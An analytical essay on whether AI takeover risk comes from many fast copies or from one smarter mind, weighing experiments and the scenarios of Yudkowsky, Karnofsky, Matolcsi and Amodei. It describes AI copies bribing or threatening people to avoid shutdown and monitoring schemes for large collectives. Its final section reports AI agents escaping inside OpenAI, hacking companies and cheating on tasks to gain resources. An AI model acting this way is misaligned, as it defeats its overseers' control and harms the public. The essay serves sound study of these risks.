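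This pattern closely matches Yudkowsky's distinction between parallel and serial work. It does not show that extra agents must do harm, because each agent in a team had a smaller budget for thinking than the agent working alone. With a larger budget, one team member could work exactly as the lone agent did and ignore the others. The experiment also did not test the advantage of choosing the best of many attempts, because the separate agents' answers were joined without being compared. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain, because each model and team type attempted only 20 problems.

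Organisation again made a large difference. In web research, agents working separately did 35 percent worse than one agent, while agents that debated did 9 percent better. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended not to help once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks, which suggests that better models have less to gain from teamwork. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in results not used to fit it. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and current models are much stronger.

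*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of larger teams, measured how many tokens, or small pieces of text, AI agents used while building applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose as the team grew further. These figures don't measure software quality, so they don't show that adding more agents made the applications worse.

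### Two results in mathematics

Two results from 2026 show AI being used in very different ways. One came from a search for unusual elliptic curves, with equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank is the number of independent families of solutions that can be written as fractions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's Claude then beat the record in days.

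The record is now at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist involved in the search, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves. All the new records use a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, although Li has found new surfaces to apply it to. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering this would take a "genuine new idea".

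The other result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October. The conjecture roughly states that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would be enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a redundant way of writing an answer, so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. The proof did not rely on the codes she knew, though she still thinks there may be one that uses a more natural code.

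The contrast fits the idea that more minds can extend a known method, while a new idea needs a better mind. Testing this would require knowing how many AI instances worked on each problem, but Quanta Magazine gives only the number of curves searched. Ordinary software can check curves in bulk, so a search of 10¹⁹ curves does not imply anywhere near that many minds.

OpenAI disclosed more, but mostly about its October release as a whole. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. OpenAI also said that most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of instances used for the Unique Games proof.

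*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) concludes from the average hours per problem that OpenAI did not use the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before. This conclusion is reasonable for a typical result but not for every one. The release covered 372 problems, so a single proof could have taken 300 hours and raised the average by less than an hour. OpenAI also said that its major result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from its standard procedure.

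The release as a whole may be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the Unique Games proof is. If most of the results came from a single agent working for a few hours, one capable mind solved problems that many mathematicians had failed to solve. But OpenAI had its model attempt about 4,000 problems, and trying many at once helped it find the ones the model could solve. The model also drew on earlier mathematicians' work, as Hanson would expect. And people were still making progress on Unique Games. Three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

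## Copying and speed in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists advantages an AI could have before any improvement in the quality of its thinking, starting with speed and ending with the ability of copies to trade experience. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate the relative value of these advantages.

The ability of copies to share experience matters more to the dispute over numbers than its place in the list suggests. Yudkowsky's argument about companies applies less well to copies that could take in what another copy had learned, because they would not need to put it into words the way employees do. If they could share enough, it would also be hard to say whether they were many minds or one.

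### The 10,000-fold estimate

The book's estimate of speed starts from hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Taking one billion switches and allowing 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one neural spike gives

10⁹ ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

A mind sped up this much would do about 27 years of thinking in a day.

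The 1,000 operations must happen one after another. Recording how strongly a single neuron is firing might take hundreds of transistors, but they can switch at the same time, so they require more hardware but no extra time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a spike whose strength has to be read 1,000 times along its path, with each reading affecting the next. They consider this generous, because biology tends to do much more in parallel than in sequence.

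They add that the figure is not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need, and that it leaves out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. They know of no scientific consensus on how much circuitry that decision takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps. With 100,000 steps per spike, the mind would be a hundred times as fast as a person, and with ten million it would be no faster.

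The AI researcher Ege Erdil had objected to this kind of comparison before the book appeared. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), he worked out how fast a language model could produce text on the chips of the time. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token a typical model had to do about 200 matrix multiplications (the basic operation of a neural network) one after another. A chip worked efficiently only if each multiplication took at least 100 microseconds or so. At that rate, each token takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks of the chip's clock, and the model produces 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed.

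A chip can serve many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so Erdil thought AI's advantage lay in doing many things at once. He saw no meaningful sense in which the models of the time thought faster than people. In the discussion below the post, he compared a person typing about one word a second with a model writing about 20. He also noted that more capable models take longer to produce each token, so a developer may have to give up some speed to get better thinking.

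Other hardware could be much faster. One commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a network could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3, such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Erdil called this speculative, partly because signals need time to cross such a large machine. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues more generally that AIs could become much faster than people without becoming much smarter, and that the speed of today's chatbots is a poor guide to how fast AIs could be.

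Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics allows, while Erdil described machines that people had built, so both may be right. But the first AI able to overpower humanity will run on the hardware available at the time. Erdil's figures suggest that an early human-level AI could fall well below MIRI's "minimum floor" of a nation of scientists sped up by the same factor of ten thousand.

### Sable

Parallel computing also plays a large part in the 2025 book's fictional scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. Its developer lets it work overnight on a huge number of chips.

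This can be reconciled with putting quality first, because the machines serve as parts of one enlarged mind. But the story assumes that extra hardware makes the thinking better, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about. The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't settle the question, because they used separate agents that had to send each other messages.

### Karnofsky's population of copies

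Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he points out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains one already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

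He expects the population to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. Even without bodies, they might bribe, persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, so that nobody could easily shut them down while they developed weapons.

The result is a ratio, so it changes with either assumption. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million of them. Karnofsky also notes that the owner might run fewer copies of a larger model, and says the total output should be at least as high. The same chips can therefore run more copies or better ones. If Yudkowsky is right about how little extra minds add, an owner who wanted to win a conflict would often do better with fewer, larger models.

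Karnofsky asks his readers to assume that the AIs coordinate against humanity, but he says little about how, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. His argument depends heavily on this premise, because several hundred million people with separate loyalties would be a large country with its own politics, and most of their effort would not go into a war.

### Matolcsi's collective

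In *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, David Matolcsi, an employee of the European AI Office, imagines a much larger workforce, with billions of copies running at a hundred times human speed. Even one billion copies would do 100 billion person-years of work in a year. That is about 300 times as much as Karnofsky's starting population would do, and by Karnofsky's figures it would take about 300 times as much hardware.

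Matolcsi takes the book to put the probability of extinction above 90 percent if anyone builds a superintelligence. His argument against this has eight steps:

1. Billions of sped-up emulations of some of his friends would soon surpass humanity.
2. Some of the same friends are decent enough that these emulations would probably not kill everyone.
3. Developers could probably use methods like today's to build AIs about as able as his friends and, under normal conditions, about as decent.
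4. Billions of sped-up copies of these AIs would surpass humanity too.
5. Together they would be a superintelligence as the book defines it.
6. They would probably not kill everyone.
7. Copying the AIs and speeding them up would still count as using methods like today's.
8. It is therefore possible to build a superintelligence in this way without being overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

The argument changes what developers could learn from testing. MIRI distinguishes the period before AIs are able to take over from the period after, and considers the transition extremely hard to survive. In Matolcsi's scenario, one copy running at normal speed can't take over, so developers are still safely in the first period. They could give it tasks lasting months, catch it when it misbehaves and retrain it. They would enter the second period only by running billions of copies at high speed.

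Matolcsi rejects the reply that a collective is not a single mind. He says AI companies already run parallel instances on one problem, and that a computer that answered every question and built nanomachines would be just as impressive if it had many parts. He allows that extra copies may not help with some tasks, such as an AI examining its own goals, but the book's definition only requires superiority at almost every task.

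Matolcsi expects that within a decade the collective could make two strawberries identical down to their cells. Yudkowsky had used that task as an example of a level of ability that nobody knows how to reach without the AI killing everyone. Matolcsi bases his forecast on how far ordinary people have come in a few centuries by working together, which is close to Hanson's reason for valuing numbers. The forecast may be too optimistic about timing, because part of that progress came from experiments and machinery that don't go faster when researchers think faster.

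Some readers thought Matolcsi had taken the book too literally. One commenter compared him to someone who is told that a nuclear power launching most of its weapons would kill a billion people, and replies that it could fire them all into the ocean. Matolcsi had already granted that developers would probably go on to build more unified minds. In the comments, he added that relying on a collective would be "deeply irresponsible", even for a civilisation that agreed to stop there.

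He still saw two arguments in the book. One is that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, and the other is that a developer careful enough to try would lose to a reckless rival. The distinction matters for the dispute over numbers because, if a collective could surpass humanity, numbers could have been enough, and a better mind would be dangerous mainly because developers would prefer it to a collective.

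MIRI has reason to doubt that such a collective would ever form, because AI may not stay at the human level for long. In *The Problem*, MIRI points out that in a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general AI improved as quickly, developers would have little time to assemble billions of human-level copies before something better replaced them. Go is a weak precedent, because few other tasks allow a program so much practice.

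### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could use the hardware that trained it to run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

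To convey the danger, Amodei imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. Unlike MIRI, he does not think it follows from first principles that they probably would.

| Source | Number of copies | Speed compared with people | Ability of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million at first | About the same | Human |
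| Matolcsi | Billions | 100 times | Clever human |
| Amodei | Millions | 10 to 100 times | Above a Nobel Prize winner |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No figure | 10,000 times or more | Far above human |

Amodei's scenario can't show that numbers alone are enough, because every AI in it is already more capable than the best people. Only Karnofsky and Matolcsi keep each copy at a human level. Amodei also recognises that the AI may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond, which would limit its speed in all four scenarios.

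### Whether good behaviour survives copying

Matolcsi's sixth step requires AIs that behave well alone to keep behaving well when there are billions of them. He suggests switching off each copy after twenty years of its own time and keeping most copies less than a year old, so that a newer copy watches every older one. Copies could also run slightly different filters, so a text that corrupted one would not corrupt them all.

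The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object most to the third step, that developers can make even one such AI decent. Another commenter, Zack_m_Davis, pointed to a chapter in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not produce the goals developers want. Matolcsi answered that they make this argument about superhuman AI, and that he would be surprised if people thought it nearly impossible to make human-level AIs basically nice.

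J Bostock rejected the sixth step. Bostock said that language models left to talk to each other for a long time drift into strange talk about spirals, candles and the void, and that a vast collective would drift too, with terrible results. Matolcsi replied that those conversations have no structure. He proposed adding fresh instances that read only the last few messages and can remove instances that have drifted. One commenter objected that this might favour whatever text was best at corrupting the fresh instances.

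The commenter plex doubted even the second step, about emulations, because billions of minds copied from one friendly person would live in conditions no human has experienced, and ideas spreading among them might have extreme effects. Someone else warned that identical minds share the same blind spots. This is a serious problem for Matolcsi's plan, which depends on some copies noticing what others miss.

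Another reply predicted that the collective would break into warring factions. People would pull parts of it towards incompatible goals, and copies that sought more resources would come to outnumber the rest. Matolcsi and Karnofsky both assume that the copies work together, so a split would also reduce what the collective could achieve.

Events in 2026 provided some evidence on these questions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It repeats podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that arose one after another over the summer. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. They also debated,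 chose leaders and pressured each other.

This episode supports Bostock's worry more than Matolcsi's hopes. The agents organised their own misconduct, and new groups did so after earlier ones had been wiped out. It only partly tests Matolcsi's precautions, which would keep fresh copies watching older ones at all times. The episode is also evidence that quality of intelligence isn't all that matters, because agents far short of superintelligence coordinated well enough to break into companies. Defeating humanity would be much harder, and the episode doesn't show whether a larger number of the same agents could have done it.
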